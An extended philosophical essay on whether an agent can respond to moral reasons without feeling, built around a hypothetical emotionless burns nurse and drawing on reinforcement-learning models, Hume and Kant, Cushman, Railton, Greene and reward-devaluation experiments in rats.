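# Responding to moral reasons without moral feeling: whether learned recognition is enough

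## What would it be to respond to a moral reason without feeling anything?

One of the oldest disputes in moral psychology is whether people need feelings to be sensitive to moral reasons. A feeling here is a consciously experienced emotion or other pleasant or unpleasant state. Most people who see someone in pain feel something themselves, and feel worse if they caused it. Some philosophers hold that reactions like these are what make a person sensitive to morality. Others think that someone could work out that an act would hurt another person, count that against the act and hold back without any such reaction. The dispute affects how to judge people with psychopathic traits and some people with brain injuries, and philosophers now raise it about artificial systems too.

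A hypothetical nurse on a burns ward feels nothing at her patients' distress. She was the same as a student, and it made her bad at the work. When a patient went quiet, she assumed he had settled and carried on. For several years, senior colleagues told her what she had missed, sent her back to ask the patient, and sometimes reprimanded her. She learned that shallow breathing, a fixed jaw and a hand closed round the bed rail usually mean pain, and that silence often does. One morning she is changing the dressing of a man who cannot speak. His breathing shortens and his hand tightens on the rail. She still feels nothing, but she infers that she is hurting him, stops, and asks for more pain relief before going on. Did she respond to his pain as a moral reason, or has she only learned when to stop?

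### Reasons, and responding to them

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a reason for acting as "a consideration that counts in favour of" the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts his phrase. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act. The fact that the dressing change hurts the patient is a moral reason against continuing. Philosophers tend to treat such reasons as facts, so this one exists whether or not the nurse notices it. Likewise, in an example in The New York Review of Books involving a driver and a pedestrian, the driver has a reason to turn the wheel even if he never turns it. That reason helps to explain what he does only if he recognises it and the recognition moves him.

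Reasons can also be outweighed by other reasons. If the old dressing will let the wound become infected, the nurse may have to go on despite the pain. If she weighed the pain properly before going on, she responded to it just as much as if she had stopped. Doing what a reason favours also doesn't show that one acted for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

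John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), divide the ability to respond to reasons into two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise considerations as reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate a problem with receptivity through Eric, who sees a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, yet would not see $1,001 or $5,000 as one. He gets the right answer at one price without understanding why it is right. They illustrate a problem with reactivity through Marcia, who is depressed and stays on the couch even though she has promised to collect a friend from the airport and knows that she ought to go.

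The nurse could go wrong in either way. She would have a gap in receptivity like Eric's if she counted a tightened hand as a reason to stop but saw no reason to stop when the same man began to thrash about. She would fail to react if she saw the pain, accepted that it counted against going on, and hurried through anyway because her shift was about to end.

Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity for responsibility. *Responsibility and Control* applies both tests to the "mechanism", the process that actually produced the act, such as Marcia's depressed deliberation. In the receptivity test described in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, an outsider conducts an imaginary interview, asking the agent about actual and hypothetical situations. The answers must form a pattern that the outsider can understand in light of the agent's own values and beliefs,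 and some of the reasons in the pattern must be moral. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the mechanism responds to a sufficient reason. Marcia passes this test, since she would presumably leave the couch if her apartment were on fire.

Neither condition mentions feeling, so anyone who thinks feeling is necessary has to say which ability fails without it or what the account leaves out. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the main doubt about psychopathy concerns receptivity, because a person can know that the law forbids an act without appreciating that it is wrong. There may also be more than two abilities to test, since *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two sub-systems. If so, skill with one sort of reason is weak evidence of skill with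 another. The nurse's case already contains one such gap, because noticing a patient's pain is different from taking it as a reason, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

### What "without feeling" can mean

The nurse could be "without feeling" in at least four senses. In the mildest, she lacks affective empathy, meaning that the patient's feelings don't cause similar feelings in her. She still has cognitive empathy, the ability to represent correctly what he thinks or feels, which is what she uses on the ward. She might also still feel guilty on learning that she had caused his pain needlessly, even if the pain itself didn't move her.

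Suppose she has no guilt or remorse either. She now lacks moral emotion, though she still dislikes toothache and enjoys her lunch. A more drastic version removes all pleasant and unpleasant states. Semler notes that some philosophers reserve the word "sentience" for the capacity to have these states. A nurse without that capacity might still see the white of the bandage, but no experience would be good or bad for her.

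The most extreme version removes phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like for the nurse to be in any state. Philosophers call such a being a zombie if it otherwise functions exactly as a human does. A zombie nurse would still take in the signs of pain, remember them, reason from them and stop. She would have what Semler, following Ned Block, calls access consciousness, which means the contents of her mental states would be available to memory and reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, one influential argument that responsibility requires consciousness is that consciousness spreads information widely through the mind, so that an agent can respond to a broad range of reasons. If that is why consciousness matters, it is not obvious that the zombie nurse lacks anything she needs to be responsible.

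The evidence on actual people mostly concerns the milder absences. Psychopathy, a graded personality construct that includes shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct, is relevant to absences of affective empathy and moral emotion. People with psychopathy do not lack feeling in general. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that prisoners high in psychopathy responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Autism is usually discussed as a contrast. Semler repeats the broad generalisation that autistic people have high affective empathy and low cognitive empathy, which would make autism mainly a test of what happens when understanding other people's minds is hard. Frontal brain injury can blunt emotional responses, including moral emotions, in patients who remain conscious and can still suffer. Of these cases, only artificial systems, including language models, might plausibly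 have no pleasant or unpleasant states and no phenomenal consciousness at all.

A finding about one of these absences therefore may not hold for another. If people without guilt judge badly, it does not follow that people who lack only affective empathy will. Good judgment in people without affective empathy also does not show that an agent that has never felt anything could judge well. A nurse without affective empathy may have once burned her own hand, and she may draw on that memory when she thinks about why burns matter. An agent that has never felt anything has no such memory, and much of the dispute is about whether it needs one.

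### Three explanations of the same act

In the story as told, the nurse has inferential recognition, meaning that she works out from evidence and learned generalisations that a moral consideration is present. But two less flattering explanations would also fit the events of that morning.

One explanation is conditioned avoidance, in which an agent withholds an act because something aversive followed it or its cues in the past, without representing what makes the act bad. The nurse was reprimanded when she carried on despite shallow breathing and clenched hands, so now she stops when she sees them. On this explanation, she need not think about the man's pain at all. For the nurse as first described, "aversive" can have its ordinary sense, since someone unmoved by other people's pain may still hate being reprimanded. In an agent with no unpleasant states, the word can only refer to a reward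 signal, a quantity that a learning system uses as a measure of how good or bad an outcome was, whether or not the system feels anything.

The other is prudential compliance, which means holding back from an act because one calculates that it would harm one's own interests. The nurse may recognize the man's pain perfectly, but it matters to her because his relatives might complain and she could lose her job. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, gives the classic example of a tradesman who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child, because his own advantage requires it. In a modern example from work on addiction, people addicted to drugs tend to hold off when a police officer is standing next to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as good evidence that their desires are not irresistible, and it is, but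 it is no evidence that they see anything wrong with taking the drug.

Under all three explanations, the nurse stops at the same moment, asks for the same pain relief, and spares the man the same amount of pain. She might even explain herself in the same words afterwards, since years of correction will also have taught her what a good nurse says. Her history doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same reprimands could have taught her about pain, given her a habit, or shown her what supervisors punish. A real nurse might also stop for several of these reasons at once.

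A model of consequences separates the nurse who infers from the nurse who merely halts at a cue. Research on artificial agents draws a roughly parallel distinction between algorithms that learn which actions to take directly from experience and algorithms that build a model of how the world works and what their actions will bring about. But the prudent nurse also needs a model of consequences, perhaps a better one. She differs from the nurse who infers because she stops to avoid the complaint rather than the man's pain. We cannot tell which of the two a nurse is from that morning on the ward, because stopping avoids both consequences. The two explanations make different predictions only about other mornings, such as one on which nobody could ever find out what she did.

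### Hume and Kant

The disagreement over whether someone like the nurse is morally competent goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". When people consider a character in general, apart from their own interest, virtue gives them a particular kind of pleasure and vice a particular kind of uneasiness. Having that uneasiness is how they find the character vicious; they do not infer the vice from the feeling. In the preceding section Hume calls reason "wholly inactive" and concludes that it cannot be the source of something as active as conscience. On this view the nurse has discovered a fact about her patient but, without some sentiment, has not yet made a moral distinction. Hume could also reply that she may feel more than she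 notices, since he thought the moral sentiment was often so gentle that people mistake it for an idea. He also claimed that nobody has ever lacked such sentiments entirely, and that only disease or madness could remove them. Research on psychopathy and brain injury bears directly on this empirical claim.

Kant imagines a man much like the nurse, who is by temperament cold and indifferent to the sufferings of others but helps them because it is his duty. Kant sees far higher worth in this than in a good-natured temperament. Unlike the prudent tradesman, the man does not act from self-interest, so right conduct without sympathy need not be self-interested. But Kant does not describe someone who learned morality from correction. He holds that the moral law comes from reason alone, and that experience only sharpens people's judgement about which cases the law applies to and helps the law influence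 what they do. The nurse's training did sharpen her judgement, by teaching her what pain looks like in a man who cannot speak. It is harder to say whether it could also have taught her that his pain counts against what she is doing, though Kant would have denied that it could.

### Four questions

The nurse's case raises four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. Can correction teach someone to recognise a moral consideration, or does it teach only which signs come before a reprimand? If the nurse has learned to recognise one, does she understand why hurting the man is wrong, well enough to explain it and to judge a new case? What moves her to stop, if she feels nothing and Hume is right that reason alone cannot move anyone to act? And is she responsible for what she does? Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes attributability (whether an act expresses the agent's character)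 from accountability (whether the agent is an appropriate target of blame, resentment and punishment). If the nurse had seen the man's hand tighten and carried on, her act might well have expressed her character, but it is less clear whether he could fairly have resented her for it or expected her to be sorry.

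## How can correction teach someone to recognise moral considerations?

A reprimand can change what the nurse on the burns ward does without teaching her anything about pain. Whether she also learns about pain depends on what she stores when someone corrects her, and on what the correction responds to. In the simplest account, which learning theorists have worked out in detail, she stores one number for each act in each kind of situation and adjusts it whenever the outcome differs from what she expected.

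### One number for each act

The adjustment follows a short rule:

new V = V + a(r − V)

V is the value stored for an act. The outcome, r, is positive if things went well and negative if they went badly. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single experience moves V. The prediction error, r − V, is the gap between what happened and what the learner expected.

A boy has just started hitting his sister. He has no history with hitting, so V starts at 0. The boy's learning rate is 0.2, and his father scolds him each time, which counts as r = −1. The first scolding produces an error of −1, and V changes by a fifth of that, to −0.2. The second time he partly expects the scolding, so the error is only −0.8 and V falls to −0.36. The third error is −0.64, which takes V to −0.488. Each scolding teaches him less than the one before because it surprises him less. V approaches −1,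 where he would fully expect the scolding and learn nothing more from it.

A version of the rule also spreads value backwards, from an act to whatever led up to it. Joshua Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, describes a rat that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room and comes to feel an urge to turn right whenever it is there. Reaching the red room then becomes a reward, so the rat also learns the turn that got it there. In the same way, the boy could learn not to raise his fist.

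The figure −0.488 doesn't show why hitting went badly. The boy would have the same figure if r had measured his sister's crying, his father's anger or the loss of his pudding. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the learner has no model of what his acts cause. Someone guided only by this number would be a clear case of conditioned avoidance.

### A model of what acts cause

A learner can instead work out what an act is likely to cause and how much each effect matters. The value of the act is then a sum over its possible outcomes:

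value of an act = sum of (probability of each outcome × worth of that outcome)

Suppose the boy, now older, thinks hitting his sister has a 90% chance of hurting her, a 50% chance of getting him scolded and an 80% chance of winning back a toy. He rates her pain at −10, the scolding at −6 and the toy at +3. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives −9 − 3 + 2.4 = −9.6, so he leaves her alone. His sister's pain is now a separate term in the calculation, which it never was in the stored number. But a boy who rated her pain at zero would get −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, and he would leave her alone too. Correction can improve a learner's estimates of what his acts cause without changing how much he cares about those effects.

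Psychologists separate the two kinds of learning in rats by changing what the outcome is worth. In a procedure that Greene quotes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed it until it loses interest in food and immediately return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, which makes sense if pressing has a stored value of its own. Under other conditions it behaves as though it knows the lever brings food it no longer wants. Rats and people seem to have both learning systems.

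Using a model takes more effort, since the learner has to think through possible acts and their effects, and can make a mistake at each step. But it also lets the learner assess acts that nobody has ever punished. The boy can work out that pushing his sister downstairs would hurt her without first doing it and being scolded.

### Cushman's proposal

In 2013 Cushman proposed that human moral judgement draws on both systems, and Greene notes that the neuroscientist Molly Crockett independently proposed the same. Cushman objected to earlier theories that set emotion against reason, because both require information and value. Someone who decides to sacrifice one person to save five must know that five is more than one and also prefer that more people live. He suggested dividing moral judgement by whether value attaches to the act itself or to its expected outcomes.

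His main illustration is the trolley problem. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though either act kills one person and saves five. Someone relying on a model of the outcomes would choose to act in both cases. But pushing people usually leads to injury and punishment, so pushing carries a negative stored value that flipping a switch doesn't.

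Cushman also points to an experiment in which people performed pretend violence, such as hitting a "leg" with a hammer when they knew it was a plastic pipe under someone's trousers. Their blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion, and constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so it is hard to explain the reaction by any outcome they expected. If ordinary people hold back from violence partly because of stored values like these, having such a value would not by itself set the nurse apart from them.

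Stored values can also attach to more than simple movements. On Cushman's account, a person can attach a negative value to a step in a plan, such as "harm a person", because plans that include this step have usually ended badly. To use that value, she would have to recognise which plans involve harming someone, which requires more than flinching at a clenched hand does, but she still would not represent what is bad about harming people.

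### Working out a rule from its violations

Much correction teaches rules that adults rarely spell out. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of parent-child conversations that found explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!". A child who hears "don't!" a few times still has to work out what the rule covers.

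Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain how a child could do this with the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. If a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the examples, the learner should favour the narrow one, and favour it more strongly with each further example that fits both. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only causing a mess or also letting one happen, and that causing a mess makes up half of the ways to break the broader rule. If someone picked three violations of the broader rule at random, the chance that all three would be cases of causing a mess is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Under the narrow rule, all three would have to be. A child who started out thinking the two rules equally likely, and then saw three cases of causing a mess, should favour the narrow rule by eight to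 one.

*Learning social rules* (2016) reports experiments that tested whether people reason this way. Participants saw sample violations in which someone's action caused an outcome, and then judged new cases. They counted other acts with other bad outcomes as violations, but not cases in which someone merely failed to prevent the outcome.

But people narrowed the rule faster than the size principle alone would suggest. In the calculation above, one example favours the narrow rule by only two to one, yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example was enough for participants to infer that a rule covered only causing the outcome. They suggest that people have met many rules about acts and have formed an "overhypothesis", a learned expectation about what rules in general are like. An innate bias towards such rules could also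 explain the result.

They tested this by varying the rules that participants learned first. Some learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others learned three that forbade producing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule in the same way. In a second study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

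Cushman's theory is that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because stored values attach to acts. That may well explain why poisoning someone feels worse than withholding the antidote. It does not easily explain why three unfamiliar rules changed how participants in these experiments interpreted a fourth, since they had never been punished under any of them. The experiments do not rule out an innate bias, but they show that evidence overrides any such bias.

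Learners also have to work out whom a rule protects or binds. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a made-up rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whether the rule applied only to that group. Seven- and eight-year-olds and adults adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Adults and children extended rules to outsiders more often than an unbiased statistical model predicted, which fits poorly with the common view that people are born ready to learn tribal rules.

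A learner can reason well from her examples and still learn a bad rule. Partington and colleagues mention the Mbuti, who reportedly thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A child who saw adults object only to thefts within the group would be right to infer that their rule covered only those thefts. But she would not have learned whether the villagers had an equal claim to their own property.

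Many acts also fall under no rule that anyone has taught. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, say a learner can assume either that such acts are permitted unless a rule forbids them, or that they are forbidden unless a rule permits them. Their experiments suggest that adults can infer which assumption to make from the kind of rules they have learned. A learner who had been taught only prohibitions might reasonably make the first assumption. If she had no concern of her own about harm, she would then think that a harmful act nobody had mentioned was allowed, however skilfully she had inferred the scope of the rules.

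### Railton on intuition as learning

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that experience can teach much more than a list of prohibitions. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that the affective system, the part of the mind that assigns value and produces feelings, learns flexibly. Many psychologists had treated moral intuitions as fast, automatic reactions of this system. Greene retells Railton's example of a defence lawyer who has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She can't say exactly why, but she drops her detached style, speaks from conviction and wins. Years of dealing with people have taught her to notice things that she could not have listed.

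In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) says that learning of this kind is moral if it leads to judgements that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of any special authority. The judgements should also guide action and treat harm and benefit to the people affected as relevant in their own right. By this standard, a nurse who has learned only that her supervisor dislikes something has not learned anything moral, even if that thing is cruelty.

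Railton argues that people need no innate moral faculty to recognise moral considerations. Infants keep forming expectations about the people around them, and they learn when those expectations fail. To predict adults well, they have to distinguish what the adults want and believe from what they want and believe themselves. Railton compares this with how rats learn a maze. When a rat rests after exploring, activity in its mental map traces routes it has never taken, including short cuts. The rat can use its experience to work out new routes, and he thinks that experience of other people can likewise support moral judgements that nobody taught.

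Railton's best evidence for this independence from authority comes from young children. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) cites findings from several cultures that children of three and four question an authority's rule, and will resist following it, if they think it unduly harmful or unfair. They give the harm or unfairness as their reason. Children who had learned only what displeases adults would have no basis for objecting to adults' rules. But most of these children presumably also feel something when others are hurt, so the findings don't show whether a child without such feelings would object.

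In the same chapter, Railton extends the argument to artificial learners. He asks whether they could reliably detect and respond to ethically relevant features, which he treats as a separate question from whether they could have human feelings. A translation system can turn "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" into "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia. Similarly, he argues, an artificial system could model people's inner states from their behaviour without reliving their experience. It would also have to give their goals "intrinsic weight" when comparing possible actions.

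The translation example is good support for the claim about modelling, but not for the claim about weight. A system can learn that people are in pain by getting better at predicting what they do, and a torturer would find the same skill useful. Railton also draws a comparison with companies and governments, which hold themselves to norms and make commitments without a unified consciousness. Agents can therefore be bound by agreements without feeling anything as a whole. But companies consist of people who do feel, and those people may be the ones who make the company care about anyone else.

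### Greene's reply

Greene accepts most of what Railton says about learning, but he worries about what a well-designed learning system does with poor experience. He argues that to acquire good intuitions, a person needs good data, meaning cases that are representative of the ones she will face later. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean, for example, may do well in the Mediterranean but badly when ice fishing in Manitoba. The person also needs a good trainer, whose feedback is in line with the values that she or we ultimately hold.

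The footbridge case is his example of bad data. People recoil from pushing someone off a bridge because such acts nearly always do harm. The philosopher then asks them to suppose that this push produces the best possible result. Their learned reaction still reflects ordinary pushes, and they can override it but can't make it go away. A reaction can be learned flexibly and still be rigid at the moment of decision, so Railton's point that intuitions draw on long and varied experience does not solve this problem.

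Greene also argues that this makes consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter, more attractive. But if experience has not prepared people for the footbridge, their horror is weak evidence that pushing is wrong, and it does not follow that pushing is right. One can accept his point about unfamiliar cases and still think there is something wrong with using a man to stop a trolley. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* concludes more modestly that philosophers who appeal to their moral intuitions should give some reason to think those intuitions are trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning system produced them.

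The nurse would have the same trouble if she moved to a ward where patients were conscious but paralysed and on ventilators. They can't clench a hand, and the machine sets their breathing. If she had only stored values for the old signs, she would carry on with every dressing change. If she had a model in which moving a dressing pulls on damaged skin and damaged skin hurts, she could work out that these patients were probably in pain too, or a colleague could tell her. Greene makes a similar point about a rat whose favourite food contains an undetectable slow poison. If the rat had a model and understood English, someone could explain the danger. Without a model, the only way to make it avoid the food would be to make the food nauseating.

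Greene's example of bad training is moral conflict between groups. People learn which views their own group rewards, and those lessons can prepare them very well to get along with neighbours while entrenching prejudice against everyone else. Railton had already accepted that biased or unrepresentative experience will produce biased responses. The two philosophers still disagree, mostly about how often this happens, and neither has figures on it.

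### What the correction has to track

If the nurse's supervisor checked with the patients and corrected her whenever she had carried on through someone's pain, the best way for her to predict the corrections would be to get better at detecting pain. If the supervisor instead corrected her whenever the patient's relatives looked unhappy, she would do better to watch the relatives. Correction can teach a learner about harm when it tracks harm rather than someone's displeasure.

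Correction can fail to teach the difference between harm and displeasure because the two usually occur together. If the relatives looked unhappy exactly when the patient was in pain, no number of reprimands could teach the nurse which of the two she was supposed to mind. She would need cases in which one occurred without the other, such as a patient in agony whose relatives were chatting cheerfully. The order of her lessons matters too, because prediction-error learning stops once the outcome is fully predicted. If she could already foresee every reprimand from her supervisor's frown, the patient's clenched hand might acquire hardly any value of its own, even if she could see it each time.

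Even the conscientious supervisor might teach the nurse only that patients' pain leads to reprimands. She could come to count the pain itself against what she is doing in at least two ways. First, something that mattered only because of what followed it can acquire a value of its own, as the red room did for Greene's rat. A patient's pain might become bad in the nurse's eyes in this way, but it would owe that value to the reprimands and might lose it if they stopped. Second, she could reason from her own case. She already counts her own burns as bad, and a supervisor could ask her what makes the patient's different. If she cared about treating like cases alike, she would have to find a difference or give his pain some weight. Repeated scolding would not lead her to reason this way unless someone also asked her that question.

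Setman, in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, argues that intuitive and affective processes can respond to reasons, and that blame is one of the main ways people become attuned to reasons over time. On this view, a reprimand is more than an unpleasant consequence of an act. "He was in pain and you kept going" is unpleasant for a nurse to hear, but it also identifies what she did wrong.

### Does the learner have to feel the correction?

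The calculation requires a value for r, but the scolding doesn't have to hurt, and a program can use a number that nobody feels. Greene writes of good and bad feelings attaching to acts, which is natural when the learners are rats and people, but his argument about unrepresentative experience would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing. Cushman explicitly distinguishes emotion from the representation of value. On the statistical account of rule learning, a learner can infer a rule's scope from examples that somebody labels as violations, without reward or punishment, though she will also need some reason to obey the rule.

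Railton gives feeling a larger role in people than in machines. In 2017 he followed Hume in holding that sympathy lets people simulate what it is like to be someone else, and that this gives another person's suffering "experiential reality and force". In 2020 he said that feelings such as guilt and loyalty greatly enhance human life under shared norms, but that living under shared norms does not seem to require them. The two positions are compatible if sympathy is how people come to give weight to others, but an agent without sympathy could come to do so in another way.

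Most people also get correction from their own feelings. Greene suggests that people learn to recoil from violence partly because others punish it and partly because they find the victim's distress unpleasant. A boy who is upset by his sister's crying gets some correction from it even if his father is out of the room or doesn't care. The nurse doesn't get this kind of correction from her patients' distress. Unless she asks them, she learns that she has hurt someone only from colleagues, so she misses whatever they overlook or prefer not to see. Her seniors may therefore have helped her most by sending her back to the bedside to ask.

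## What separates responding to a reason from avoiding what was punished?

Researchers can test whether a rat presses a lever for food or just out of habit by making the food less appealing after training and seeing whether the rat presses less. They can feed the rat until it loses interest in the food, or spoil the food, as Adams and Dickinson (1981) did in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. A similar test can help show whether someone avoids an act because of the harm or because of the punishment.

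### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by pairing the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill. All the rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

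Every rat had developed an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. It also matters that the lever delivered nothing, because if pressing had produced disgusting pellets, a rat that stored only a single value for pressing could have learned to stop through ordinary prediction error. Without the pellets, a rat had to combine its earlier learning that pressing brings them with its later learning that they are disgusting.

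If a rat keeps pressing for pellets that it would refuse to eat, researchers call the pressing a habit. Habits tend to come with long practice, but Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that repetition alone is not enough. His team trained rats to press when they heard a tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less if they no longer wanted the food, whereas other procedures can produce a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In later experiments, rats that could earn food every time the tone sounded formed a habit, but rats that could earn it on only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when they can count on the result. He also found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habit goal-directed again.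 So we can't tell from the number of reprimands the nurse received whether she now stops out of habit.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, ran a version with people and punishment. Seventy-four students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant electric shock to the left or right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the student. When the warning for that wrist appeared, students pressed the pedal 74% less than before, compared with 2% less for the wrist still connected. This pattern did not differ reliably between students who had practised each signal 33 times and those who had practised it twice. The team ran four other experiments, some with several days of training, and could not produce habits by repetition in any of them.

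The students understood what the pedal was for, but like the prudent nurse, they were only protecting themselves. Testing whether someone also cares about another person's pain requires varying the punishment and the pain separately.

### Taking away the scolding

After three scoldings from his father for hitting his sister, the boy had a stored value of −0.488 for hitting. Suppose his father stops scolding him, and hitting now brings the boy nothing good or bad, so r = 0. The next time he hits her, the prediction error is +0.488, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value rises to −0.39. Two more hits without a scolding raise it to −0.31 and then −0.25, so about half of his reluctance has gone. Telling him that the scolding was over would not have changed the value, because only the results of hitting change it.

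The announcement does affect the older boy, who works from a model of what hitting causes. Once he believes his father, he no longer counts the −3 for the expected scolding. If he cares about his sister's pain, the −9 for the pain and +2.4 for the toy add up to −6.6, so he still leaves her alone. If he doesn't care, only the +2.4 is left, and he can hit her that afternoon. Prudential compliance stops as soon as the agent believes the sanction has gone, while conditioned avoidance fades with experience and a response to the harm remains.

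But the conditioned boy's reluctance fades only if he hits his sister and discovers that the scolding has stopped. Otherwise, his stored value doesn't change. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* describes the same problem in animals, which have fewer chances to learn that a threat has gone if they can keep avoiding it. Even blocking the avoidance doesn't always end it. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, experimenters trained rats to avoid a shock that followed a tone, then played the tone without the shock while preventing the rats from avoiding it. Afterwards, 75% of the rats with 20 days of training went on avoiding, compared with 37% of those with eight days. These rats had no moral reason to persist, so persistence alone is weak evidence of responding to a moral reason.

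Those rats had learned to do something to prevent a shock, whereas the boy has learned not to do something. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) treats these as different kinds of learning, and reports that punished acts often return quickly once the punishment stops. They can also return when the surroundings change. Rats that learned to press a lever in one box, then stopped after shocks in a second box, started pressing again when they went back to the first. Similarly, a boy who hits nobody at home might hit other children at school.

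A decline after correction ends isn't conclusive either. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, point out that living creatures' abilities decline without practice and feedback, even sophisticated ones such as speaking a second language. If nobody corrected the nurse for ten years, she might get worse at reading her patients while still treating their pain as a reason to stop what she was doing. One could distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of concern by telling her that a patient was in pain and seeing whether she stopped.

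### Unlike cases

A learner's response to new cases gives further evidence. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness, meaning the range of conditions in which it appears. A dog has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit on command if it obeys its owner almost every time but ignores the same command from anyone else.

Learning from punishment can be very narrow. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues explain that when experimenters punish rats for pressing one of two levers, rats that have learned what the press causes give up that lever and keep using the other, while rats that have merely become afraid press both less. Experimenters can even punish a rat for pressing a lever but not for lifting it. A boy who learned not to hit in this way might start pinching instead.

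Suppose a boy who has been scolded for hitting his sister refuses to shut her in a dark cupboard, though nobody has ever scolded him for anything like that. Shutting her in has little in common with hitting her except that both would distress her, so his refusal is some evidence that he responds to her distress. But he might also refuse because he guesses that his father would be furious. And if he did shut her in, he might still care about her but not know that small children are afraid of the dark. The test is most informative when the boy knows that the act would distress her and thinks nobody will find out.

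### Defeating considerations

Someone who responds to a reason should also notice when it does not apply or when something else matters more. Philosophers call a consideration that cancels or outweighs a reason a defeater. Suppose a patient's arm is completely numb from an injection, but his hand tightens on the rail because he has a muscle disorder. He tells the nurse that nothing hurts. If nobody is watching, the nurse who cares about pain will stop for a man who is really in pain but not for this patient. The nurse with the habit of stopping when a hand tightens will stop for both, and the prudent nurse need not stop for either.

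Other defeaters outweigh the reason without removing it. A boy who has learned never to grab his sister should still grab her if she steps in front of a car. When the nurse has to continue a painful dressing change because of the risk of infection, the patient's pain should still affect how she does it. She might work faster or warn him before each movement.

A conditioned learner can imitate some of this sensitivity to defeaters. Experimenters can teach a rat that pressing a lever brings a shock only when a light is on, and supervisors could likewise teach the nurse to carry on whenever a chart has a red sticker. A prudent nurse will also attend to infection, since infections get nurses into trouble. Sensitivity to a defeater is better evidence that she is responding to a reason when nobody has taught her that defeater and it doesn't affect her own prospects. People can also lack this sensitivity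 for reasons unrelated to morality. The people who recoiled from hitting a plastic pipe knew that it hurt nobody, so a learned reaction can survive a defeater even in someone who cares about harm.

### What if someone in charge allowed it?

A child who thinks hitting is wrong only because the teacher forbids it should think it would be fine if the teacher allowed it. The moral/conventional test, which comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators, builds on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls their influence on the subject enormous. In the test, an interviewer describes a harmful act, such as hitting another child, and a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The interviewer then asks how serious each act is, why it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed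 it, and whether it would be wrong at another school with no rule against it.

According to *Questioning origins*, the best-known finding is that children as young as three or four distinguish moral norms from conventions. Turiel concluded that people treat moral norms as holding everywhere and independently of authority, and apply them especially to harm, unfairness and violations of rights, while they treat conventions as local arrangements. If he is right, testing whether someone makes this distinction might show whether they grasp morality, and researchers have tested people with psychopathic traits for that purpose.

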